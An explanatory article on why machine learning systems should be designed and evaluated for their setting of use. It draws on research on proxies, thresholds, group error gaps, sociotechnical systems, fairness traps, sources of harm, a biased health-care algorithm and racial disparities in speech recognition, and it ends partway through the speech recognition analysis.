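# Designing machine learning systems for the setting in which they are used

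## How machine learning systems are built, and what a setting of use is

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that distinguishes cancerous moles from harmless ones, a developer collects thousands of photographs, labels each one as cancerous or harmless, and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished function is called a model. Companies and public bodies use models to transcribe speech, read X-rays and choose which welfare applications to investigate.

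A model's setting of use, or deployment context, is the circumstances in which it operates: the people, the place, the equipment, and the institution and its purpose for the model. Developers often work away from this setting, with data from elsewhere, and researchers disagree about how much that matters and what to do about it.

### Building a screening tool

In an imaginary small-town clinic, a nurse photographs a patient's mole with a phone, software returns a score between 0 and 1, and a patient with a high score goes to a skin specialist in the city. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the stages that a project to build such a tool typically goes through. At every stage, the developer assumes something about the clinic, often without noticing.

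She begins by choosing what to predict. The clinic wants to know who needs a specialist, but no archive records that, so she uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as whether a doctor ordered a biopsy. The proxy works only if doctors ordered biopsies for the patients who needed them, and did so equally readily for all kinds of patients. Suresh and Guttag give an invented example of how this goes wrong. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by adding photographs of women. Her colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable, so he adds more women to his data too. This changes nothing, because his labels were other people's ratings of the candidates, and the new ratings came from the same source and carried the same prejudice.

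The next step is to collect data. Our developer gets her photographs from a university hospital, where trained staff took them in good light of patients referred by another doctor. The town clinic photographs anyone who walks in, using phones under a ceiling lamp. Suresh and Guttag call the people represented in the data the development population and the people the system is later used on the use population. The two may differ. They note that data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that data from Boston thirty years ago may not represent Boston now. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use, such as blurred phone pictures in place of sharp hospital ones.

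In training, the developer sets some photographs aside for later and searches for the function *f* that minimises the average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the rest, where *x* is a photograph, *y* its label and *J* the penalty for a wrong answer. If only 5% of the photographs show dark skin, mistakes on them can add only a little to the average, so the function with the lowest average can still do badly on dark skin. Suresh and Guttag point out that this can happen even when the data mirror the population exactly, since a group that is 5% of the population will also be 5% of the data. By minimising a plain average, the developer assumes that one function suits all the clinic's patients and that a mistake is equally serious whichever patient it affects.

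She then tests the model on the held-out photographs, which were not used in training, to check that it has not merely memorised its examples. But these photographs come from the same hospital, so the test estimates how the model would do on more of that hospital's patients. She may also report a result on a benchmark, a shared, fixed data set and scoring method that researchers use to compare models. One well-known benchmark, ImageNet, contains 1.2 million labelled pictures. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of them come from the United States and 1% from China.

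Researchers normally test a model on data from the same distribution as its training data. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that tested a model, 175 did this and 53 used test data from a different distribution (some did both). Only 26 gave error bars or any other measure of variation. The survey covers published research, so it isn't direct evidence of how companies test products before selling them. Hutchinson and colleagues worry about developers who test the way researchers do, because tests designed to show which learning method is better may not tell a clinic how a model will affect its patients.

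To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system outputs "yes" (here, "refer"). Suppose the clinic photographs 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have cancer, and the developer compares two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, out of 50 | 10 | 3 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 6% |
| Healthy patients referred, out of 950 | 95 | 285 |
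| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Total referrals | 135 | 332 |

The false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that the system rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that it accepts. Lowering the threshold reduces the first and raises the second. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide to this trade-off. It is 89.5% at the higher threshold and 71.2% at the lower, but a program that never referred anybody would reach 95%. Another popular measure, the area under the curve, averages over all possible thresholds, so Hutchinson and colleagues warn that it is little help in judging the one threshold a clinic will use.

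The right threshold depends on how many appointments the specialist has, how far away the city is, and whether a patient whom the tool wrongly clears is likely to come back. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares hiring with criminal justice. The arithmetic is the same in both settings, but different people bear the errors. Software that wrongly passes a job applicant makes some extra work for the employer, whereas a wrong rejection ends that applicant's chances. In a court, wrongly marking a defendant as dangerous can keep them locked up.

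Finally, the clinic uses the tool, and the developer's remaining assumptions are about what other people will do. The developer assumes that the nurse will hold the phone steady and follow the advice, and that the patient can afford the trip. Selbst and colleagues give the example of the risk scores that some American judges receive when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A vendor might guarantee that certain thresholds keep racial disparity below a fixed level, but judges follow such scores only some of the time, and the guarantee may not hold when they don't.

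### Group gaps and word errors

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 50 patients with cancer have light skin and 10 have dark skin, and at the higher threshold the tool misses 6 of the light-skinned patients and 4 of the dark-skinned patients. The false negative rate is 20% overall, but 15% for light-skinned patients and 40% for dark-skinned patients. A difference in error rates or outcomes between groups of people is called a group gap. This one can be reported as a difference (25 percentage points) or as a ratio (about 2.7 to 1), and the choice affects how large it sounds. The estimate is also imprecise because it relies on only 10 dark-skinned patients, a common problem with small groups.

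Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, has its own measure. The word error rate adds up the words that the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and divides by the number of words the speaker said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a doctor says "take two tablets after meals" and the transcript reads "take ten tablets meals", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%. Writing "pills" for "tablets" would count as much as writing "ten" for "two".

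Hutchinson and colleagues describe that kind of indifference as one of a series of simplifications. An evaluator starts out wanting to understand a model and its surroundings. She considers only consequences, leaving aside how the developer obtained the data. She reduces the surroundings to inputs and correct answers, then drops the inputs, so she can no longer see which patients the errors affect. She turns each person's benefit or harm into a number and averages the numbers, treats all failures as equal, and assumes that the test data resemble the data the model will receive in use, which leaves her with only accuracy on a sample. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions may be unavoidable, but they ask evaluators to write them down and examine them.

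### Where "sociotechnical" and "situated" come from

The idea that a machine and the people around it form a single system is older than machine learning, and it came from research on British coal mining. In the late 1940s the newly nationalised industry was adding machinery, but productivity wasn't rising as expected. Men were leaving, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, examined how mechanisation had changed the work in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951). Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug its own short face and did every task together. The mechanised longwall method spread men along a long face and split the work between shifts, so no team saw the whole job. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations'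 *Sociotechnical Systems*, efficiency rose, but morale fell and the men began blaming one another.

In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls how Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, working with modern equipment in groups that swapped roles and largely supervised themselves. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high, unlike at the ordinary coalfaces in the same pit. Trist concluded that the same machinery can be used with different ways of organising work, and that both output and job satisfaction depend on the fit between people and equipment. This is why people, rules and machines considered together as one working whole are called a sociotechnical system.

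The comparison did not isolate the effect of organisation, because the coal face differed too. Better roof control had made shorter faces possible in the Haighmoor. The freedom to choose also eventually ended. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that miners' self-governing groups survived new technologies and new pay systems but disappeared when full automation arrived with built-in surveillance.

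The term "situated" comes from a study of people using a photocopier. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had heard that customers found a new copier too complicated, which baffled its designers. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis that became a book in 1987, she filmed people using the copier for the first time, some of them in pairs so that they would talk through what they were doing. The copier had an "expert help system". The user specified a job, and the system selected a plan for it and displayed the instructions one at a time. It used sensors to detect when someone opened a cover or pressed a button. Before each new display, the system worked backwards from the last step of the plan until it reached a step whose conditions the machine's current state did not meet.

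This often worked. When two users repeated a job with the document still in place, the program skipped the steps they had already done and seemed to have followed what they were doing. Later the same two were making two-sided copies of a bound journal, which meant first producing an unbound master copy. They made the master, found the copied pages in the wrong order, and started again. Their goal had not changed, so they left the job description alone, and the display showed the instructions for setting up the bound journal again. They waited, and one of them tried to trick the machine by opening and closing part of it, before they worked out that they had to declare the document "not bound". The program's designers had given it access to the users only "through a key-hole", in Suchman's phrase. It kept no history and could not hear them talking.

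Suchman's tapes show how such breakdowns happen, and the same backward check produced both the success and the failure. The tapes cannot show how often breakdowns happen, because she chose tasks she knew gave beginners trouble. She concluded that plans are resources people consult along the way, and that people fit their actions to the circumstances as they meet them, which she called situated action.

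Fifteen years later, the computer scientist Mark Ackerman asked whether better-informed designers could solve the problem, and largely answered no. *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW* (Ackerman, 2000) reviews research on software for groups of people working together ("computer-supported cooperative work") and identifies a social–technical gap between what designers know people need and what they know how to build. Ackerman's main example is a proposed web standard that would let a browser compare a site's privacy practices with its user's preferences and release personal data accordingly. A professor may want to keep his home number from students in general and still give it to one honours student for a consultation. He does this without thinking, but to get software to do it he must define categories, assign people to them and remember to switch, and he will often get it wrong. Ackerman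 finds that systems lack the nuance and flexibility of ordinary conduct. They also lack its useful vagueness, since people seldom settle exactly which role they are playing.

*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) applies Ackerman's idea to machine learning. It treats a test score as a proxy for what people in some setting require of a model, and any one score may capture only one aspect of those requirements. The biopsy example involved the same problem at the other end of the process.

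### The thesis and its rival

The argument for designing a system around its setting of use rests on two claims, one about fairness and one about robustness. The first is that whether a system treats groups acceptably depends on who those groups are, which errors hurt them and what the institution does with the output, so examining the model alone cannot settle the question. Selbst and colleagues, who describe five "traps" for designers who leave out the social context, go further. They call fairness a property of social systems like employment and criminal justice, and consider it a category error to apply the term to the tools inside them. The second claim is that good results on one population and one set of equipment are weak evidence that a system will be robust, meaning that it will keep working when those conditions change. If both claims are right, a developer should choose the data,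 labels, model, test and threshold with the place of use in mind, and should test the system there.

The rival view is that a good enough general model works anywhere. Selbst and colleagues trace its appeal to the education of programmers, who learn to admire code that anyone can reuse for anything. There is also a serious argument for it. A model built from the photographs of several hundred clinics, with every sort of phone and skin, will encounter fewer unfamiliar cases than one fitted to a single town, and a single town may have only a few dozen examples of cancer. More data did help the smile detector. On this view, distribution shift is a shortage of variety in the data, and developers can expect to overcome it.

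A defender of the thesis can accept all this for blurred photographs and still point to the hiring model, where more data didn't help because the labels measured the wrong thing. More photographs also won't show how many appointments the specialist has. The disagreement is over how many failures in use are like the smile detector's and how many are like the hiring model's. Real cases can help settle this. When a system failed in some place and later improved, we can check whether a better general model was enough or whether somebody had to change the label, the threshold or the routine around the machine.

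## Why fairness and accuracy depend on the setting

The risk score that an American judge receives before a trial is often an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing. The judge then chooses between release on a promise to return, release on bail, and jail. A defendant can experience that decision, rather than the score, as fair or unfair. Selbst and colleagues base their argument on this difference between the score and the decision.

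### Three frames

How much of this an evaluator examines depends on where she draws the system's boundary. Selbst and colleagues describe three possible boundaries, which they call frames.

In the algorithmic frame, a developer has already chosen the inputs and labels, and checks only how well the model's outputs match the labels on new data. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness can't be defined within this frame, because the goal is to capture the relationship between inputs and labels, whatever it is. If the labels reflect prejudice, a model scores better by reproducing that prejudice more closely.

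The data frame includes the inputs and labels, so a researcher can ask where they came from and whether one group receives more false positives than another. Much research on fair machine learning uses this frame. Some researchers try to remove bias from the data before training, and others add a measure of fairness to the penalty that training minimises. Selbst and colleagues consider this frame an advance, but they think researchers who use it are still trying to express bias mathematically and exclude everything else.

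The sociotechnical frame also includes the judge, the court and its rules. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants, so its vendor can truthfully report no gap between the groups. A judge who disagrees with some of the recommendations releases 15 of the 30 white defendants but only 5 of the 30 Black defendants, so 15 white and 25 Black defendants go to jail. Inspecting the software would not reveal this disparity. Other judges might defer to the score because it looks rigorous.

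The example shows that equal error rates in the tool are not enough to ensure fair treatment, and this is enough to support designing around the setting. It does not establish Selbst and colleagues' stronger claim of a category error. We can still know, without watching a judge, that a tool with a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants will make fair treatment harder in any court that follows its scores.

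### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five traps. The first, the framing trap, is the mistake of checking only whether the software is fair when the promise was that the whole court would be fair.

The portability trap is the mistake of assuming that a solution made for one social setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for a project in West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had considered different electrical sockets but not how villagers would share a generator, or how anyone would meter the electricity and pay for it. Researchers on fair machine learning have built a similarly portable "fair wrapper", which goes around any model to correct its outputs. Selbst and colleagues doubt that the same wrapper can work in both hiring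 and criminal justice, or even in two courts with different local concerns.

A developer falls into the formalism trap by treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. A developer can prove mathematically that two definitions conflict, but Selbst and colleagues argue that it is possible to decide which one matters only by considering the social context.

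They also doubt that any formula could be complete. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires the same woman for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's, and some researchers have turned this rule into a measure of bias. In law, it is only a first step. A court then asks whether the employer's test was related to the job and whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the humanities, found 20 humanities articles that similarly complain that people who build these systems fail to address the complexity of social life. This count does not show whether the complaint is right.

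The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a technology will change the people and institutions around it. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing power struggle, disputing who could run the machines and who could interpret the pictures. Software can also change how people answer questions. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, and a defendant who realises how the answer will be used has a reason to lie. If many lie, the answers will no longer resemble those the developers used to build the software. A dangerousness score may also affect how judges sentence. Criminal law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and the score may lead judges to favour the one purpose it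 relates to.

Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best solution may involve no technology. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone facing a nonviolent charge by default, and would then need fewer predictions. Seven of the humanities articles in *Fairness Across Fields* go further and argue that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to work through the traps in reverse order, so that they consider whether to build a system before they consider how to build it.

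### One test in two towns

Robustness also depends on the setting, as simple arithmetic shows. A hypothetical test detects 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the people who are well (its specificity). A hospital uses it on patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease, 20% of whom are ill. A village then uses it to screen everybody, and 2% are ill.

| | Hospital | Village |
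|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who are ill | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

The general formula, where *p* is the share of people who are ill, is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The same test is 90% accurate in both places, yet a hospital doctor can reasonably act on an alarm, while in the village more than four in five alarms are false. To match the hospital, where 69% of alarms are correct, there could be only 8 false alarms among the village's 980 healthy people, a false positive rate of 0.8% instead of 10%. A threshold strict enough for that would probably miss more of the 20 people who are ill. This example is mild because only how common the disease is changes. Researchers who move chest X-ray models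 between hospitals also have to handle different images.

The same table shows how ProPublica and Northpointe could both have a point. If the columns stand for two groups of defendants and "ill" means that the person reoffends, the error rates are equal in the two groups, but a warning is right 69% of the time in one group and 16% in the other. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, a developer can make warnings equally reliable only by making the error rates unequal. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) observe in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* that no system can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, and that designers get little guidance on which to choose.

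A statistician would call the move to the village a distribution shift, find out how common the disease is there, and adjust for it. Selbst and colleagues accept that such methods give limited portability, but object that they represent a setting only as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, which is how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Two villages could have the same patients, phones and diseases, while one has a specialist next door and the other is six hours from the nearest one. The joint distribution would be identical in both, so there would be no shift to adjust for, but the villages should not use the same threshold.

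Part of the decision to refer a patient can be written as a formula. Suppose the model's score is the true probability *p* that the patient is ill, an unnecessary referral does harm *a*, and a missed illness does harm *b*. Referring the patient makes sense when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, that is, when *p* is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). This threshold is 0.1 if a missed illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and 0.25 if it is three times as bad.

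But the costs aren't in the data, so somebody has to ask the people concerned, and they may disagree. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of software that predicts who will commit crimes. The police may care most about identifying everyone who is dangerous, while residents may care most about not being wrongly suspected. The formula also assumes that people won't change their behavior once the tool is in use.

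### Seven sources of harm

The traps are mistakes in how designers think about a system. Suresh and Guttag instead sort harms by the project stage where they arise. Their early version listed six sources of harm, and the 2021 version added a seventh, learning bias.

They write a project as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* picks people from a population. Two more, *r* and *t*, turn what the developer cares about into inputs and labels that she can record. Training produces the model *f*, and *k* computes its test score. In use, a function *h* combines the model's output with other information *z* to give a decision *d*:

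*d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*)

In the courtroom, *h* is the judge. The notation helps locate the link in the chain where each harm enters, since repairing a different link may not reduce that harm.

Historical bias can arise even if the developer samples and measures perfectly, because the data can accurately describe a world that is itself unfair. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An image search for "CEO" in which 5% of the pictures showed women would have been accurate, but people could still reasonably object to it, and Google changed its results to show more women. Collecting more of the same kind of data won't fix this problem, but deliberately collecting data that differ from the world might.

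Representation bias occurs when the data contain too few examples of some of the people the system will affect. Models trained on ImageNet, which has too few pictures from outside North America and Western Europe, are worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. This is a problem with *s*, and adding pictures from the underrepresented places can solve it if the labels are correct.

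Measurement bias comes from *r* and *t*, when the developer's proxy is too crude or works differently for different groups. If managers watch one factory more closely than another, they will record more mistakes there, which may persuade them to watch it even more closely. COMPAS has a similar fault because its developers used arrests as a proxy for crime. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there.

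Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over time, but its levels vary in complex ways with ethnicity and gender. A single model may therefore work poorly for every group, even if all groups are equally represented in the data. Researchers studying the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago found a similar problem with language. They hired people from the community to interpret the tweets and learned that some phrases that might sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. Developers can respond with a model that allows for differences between groups. Hiding group membership from the model, a popular idea of fairness, probably won't fix the problem.

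The way developers train a model can also widen the performance gap between groups, which is called learning bias. Shrinking a model to save memory removes part of what it learned, and what remains tends to be the most common patterns. Some privacy techniques, which limit how much a model can reveal about the people in its data, also reduce the influence of unusual examples. In both cases, the gap can grow even though the data have not changed.

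Evaluation bias comes from the data used to test a system. Dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two benchmarks for software that analyses faces. A program that failed on every dark-skinned woman in IJB-A and on nobody else would still score 95.6%. Commercial products performed much worse on dark-skinned women, but these benchmarks did not reveal the gap. After researchers reported it, other developers began testing on more balanced sets of faces.

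Deployment bias is harm that arises because people use a system in a way or place its developers did not plan for. For example, some courts have used scores predicting future crime to help set the length of sentences. Developers usually do not control the person or institution using the system, so Suresh and Guttag can suggest only partial remedies, such as models that people can interpret and displays that make uncertainty clear.

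They deliberately offer no table of remedies, because one might imply that a complete set exists. They also allow the categories to overlap. The face products, for example, probably had both representation bias in training and evaluation bias in testing, so fixing only the benchmark would have revealed the problem without solving it.

The smile detector had representation bias, and the hiring model had measurement bias. More data would not fix deployment bias, since a judge could still use a score for the wrong purpose. Speech recognition can help test whether bigger models close gaps between groups.

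### Medical spending as a measure of illness

The best-measured example of a bad label comes from software that selects patients for extra care. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and more appointments with doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

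Outsiders can rarely examine such products, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the inputs, scores and patients' later health records for one widely used tool. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

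This happened because the software predicted spending on health care, which its developers had used as a proxy for medical need. In a given year the hospital's Black patients cost more on average than its white patients, $8,442 against $7,540, so comparing the averages would not have revealed a problem. But Black patients also had more active illnesses, 1.90 against 1.20, which works out to about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. This calculation is crude because illnesses differ in cost, but it shows the direction of the error. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports Obermeyer's explanation that Black patients buy less care for the same conditions, partly because of unequal access and a historical distrust of health providers.

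To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap in health between Black and white patients at the cut-off. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest from an American health care foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of the patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to the summary in the journal *Science*, they found that the racial bias disappeared when they reformulated the software so that it no longer used cost as a measure of need.

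As with the hiring model, more data would not have helped, because a better model of spending would have predicted more precisely that hospitals spend less on Black patients. The case partly supports designing for the setting, since only someone who asked what the programme was for could see the error. But any hospital with such a programme could use software that predicts illness instead of cost, without tailoring it to each site. The case is therefore better evidence that developers must know an institution's purpose than that they must know every site.

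The hospital wanted to help the patients who would gain most from the programme, and it assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Even a correct prediction of who will be ill cannot confirm this, because the assumption is about the programme's effect on patients.

### Eleven mismatches in care work

Obermeyer and colleagues could study their problem from records, but some problems are visible only to someone who watches people work. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) studied an English social welfare organisation as it introduced a tool to help prevent falls among older people. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the lead author spent more than 100 hours observing and held 53 interviews. The team then reviewed 22 long-running studies of similar tools and refined its findings in five workshops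 with 15 practitioners. It identified eleven kinds of mismatch between a tool and the work around it.

| Stage | Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | A hospital changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test, while installing a tool that warned of worsening patients |
| | Poor environmental conditions | Staff photographed patients' eyes in rooms that were not dark enough |
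| | Data restrictions | An Indian health project wanted to find people who missed out on care because of caste, but recording caste would have exposed them to misuse of the data |
| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff rely on what they can see of a patient, which the tool has no record of |
| | Mismatched objectives | Child welfare workers look for immediate danger, while the tool predicts long-term risk |
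| | Decision point disconnect | Overworked nurses could not print the tool's medical histories and take them to the doctors |
| Acting on it | Insufficient causal information | Staff tried to choose services from a list of predictive factors, but the factors were not things they could change |
| | Value conflicts | A trial of a tool for eye doctors started a dispute about a doctor's right to disagree |
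| Throughout | Disrupted workflows | A tool for detecting sepsis removed the need for staff to talk face to face |
| | Limited understanding | Radiologists struggled with predictions that differed from their own judgment |
| | Additional labour | Care workers had to collect and enter data for the tool |

Reinmund and colleagues think earlier writers explained such problems too narrowly. One explanation, close to the five traps argument, is that designers' training leaves them with a simplified picture of social life. The other, which they trace to Ackerman, is that technology is too rigid for human behaviour. Both explanations place the problem in design and leave out what users do. Reinmund and colleagues propose three ways a mismatch can arise. Managers far from the patients may set a tool's target early, for instance to save money in the long term. The technology may be unable to represent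 something that matters. Or users may depart from the designers' plan, as when a nurse gives more weight to how a patient looks than to the score.

The charge is partly unfair, because Selbst and colleagues do discuss users, including judges who ignore scores and defendants who lie on a questionnaire. But they treat this behavior mainly as something a designer should have anticipated. Reinmund and colleagues argue that people adapt a tool to their work after it arrives, in ways that no designer determines beforehand, much as Suchman found with the photocopier.

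The eleven mismatches cannot establish how often a better general model would be enough. More varied training data might solve the problem of badly lit rooms, but it would not help nurses who cannot get to a printer. Most entries in the table look more like the printer problem, but Reinmund and colleagues were looking for mismatches between tools and working practice, so they were bound to find mostly problems of that kind. They also observed only one organisation themselves, did not count how often each problem occurs, and call their account of the three routes provisional.

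### Objections and replies

Selbst and colleagues reason from court software and from sociological studies of older technology, such as generators and CT scanners, and did no fieldwork for their paper. Later researchers on machine learning in organisations have complained that the traps have no empirical grounding and lead only to high-level advice. For example, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to several fields of AI research and concludes that all of them are liable to fall into the formalism trap. Such a general warning gives an engineer little help in deciding what to change.

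Selbst and colleagues could reply that they set out to offer a process, not a solution, and that parts of the process are concrete. They suggest a pilot study to test whether judges follow the recommendations, a formal way for defence lawyers to dispute a score, and a written statement of a tool's intended uses and limits. Later studies also provide some evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the damage from a badly chosen label, and Reinmund and colleagues documented what happens between the software and the patient. Neither study compared projects that worked through the five traps with projects that did not, so the advice may be sensible, but no one has shown that it produces better systems.

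*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) recounts how early researchers promised universal definitions of fairness and off-the-shelf corrections, and how critics rejected the idea that fairness is a technical property of a model. Dolata and colleagues, who reviewed 310 articles, agree that fairness is a social matter, but they warn that a purely social approach may also fail because it ignores the technology. For example, a government might forbid organisations to collect data on gender or ethnicity in order to prevent discrimination, but developers need those data to find and correct gaps between groups.

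Software designed for many settings can still show how it is used in each one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that well-designed general software can make oversight easier, because it can log decisions, enforce limits and let people intervene wherever it runs. Badly designed software makes oversight harder by hiding what it does. For example, if a skin-screening tool recorded every time a nurse overruled it, the records would show how nurses' habits differ between clinics. Reusable software is therefore not necessarily a mistake, though a log is useful only if someone reads it and has the authority to act.

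Cost is a harder problem. A company with 500 customers cannot send a sociologist to each, and a small clinic cannot commission its own model. Selbst and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They call designing for every social circumstance "an overwhelming and impossible task" and admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of simplification. As a compromise, they propose including at least one social element, such as the judge's decision, along with technical elements such as the score, and stating clearly which parts of the system an evaluation covers. Researchers who never work near an application can at least state the limits of their results.

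Another response is to let the people in the setting do some of the testing. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) describes a tool called Kaleidoscope for cases where someone else has already built the model. Its users turn their unwritten sense of how a model should behave in their setting into explicit tests. This saves the developer work but gives more to staff who may already be short of time, and additional labour is one of the eleven mismatches.

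Small numbers also limit local testing. If the village screens 1,000 people and the test detects 18 of the 20 who are ill, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. For a precise answer, a clinic would have to screen many thousands of people or pool its results with other clinics. Other checks need hardly any data. A visitor could find out in a day how far away the specialist is, whether the room is dark enough for the camera, and whether the nurses have time to print the reports.

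## Speech recognition and Black speakers in the United States

Speech recognition is a fairly direct test of the view that a good enough general model works anywhere. In 2020, researchers measured how much worse commercial systems transcribed the speech of Black Americans than that of white Americans. Developers have since trained larger models on far more audio, so we can check whether the gap has closed.

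### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The 73 Black speakers came from a collection devoted to African American English, a variety with its own pronunciation and grammar that many Black Americans speak to varying degrees. Interviewers recorded them in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina, a rural and almost entirely Black town. The 42 white speakers came from a separate collection, recorded in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, California.

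The team extracted snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then matched the two groups' snippets by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 snippets from each group and 19.8 hours of audio in total. All five systems transcribed every snippet, and the team compared the results with transcripts made by people.

The average word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Every system made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women.

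These averages understate how often the transcripts were unusable. If a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is unusable, the software failed on 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'. The share was about 14 times as high for Black speakers, although their average error rate was less than twice as high.

Error rates also differed between the three Black communities. The median was 0.38 in Princeville and 0.31 in Washington but 0.20 in Rochester, close to the 0.18 and 0.15 for white speakers in Sacramento and Humboldt. To find out why, a linguist counted features of African American English in 50 snippets from each of the three places and divided by the number of words. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The linguist found five features in those 13 words, a density of 0.38. The average density was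 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, so the three places ranked the same way on density as on error rate. A single error rate for "Black speakers" therefore obscures the fact that the software worked about as well in Rochester as it did for white Californians, but much worse in Princeville and Washington.

### Words or sounds

Speech recognisers of that period generally had two parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, estimated which sounds the speaker had made. A language model, trained on text, estimated which words were likely to come next, such as "fence" after "the dog jumped over the". A developer who wants to close the gap needs to know which part causes it, because better training text will not improve the acoustic model.

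Koenecke and colleagues first checked vocabulary. Google's system knew at least 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that the white speakers used, so missing words could not explain the gap. Next they measured perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | the words before it))

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The companies' language models were secret, so the team used public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. Its perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers', so the Black speakers were easier to predict, probably partly because they used fewer different words. GPT-2 did predict some African American grammar badly, giving "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a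 pastor". But the linguist had found an average of only 0.5 such grammatical features per snippet, compared with 3.5 features of pronunciation.

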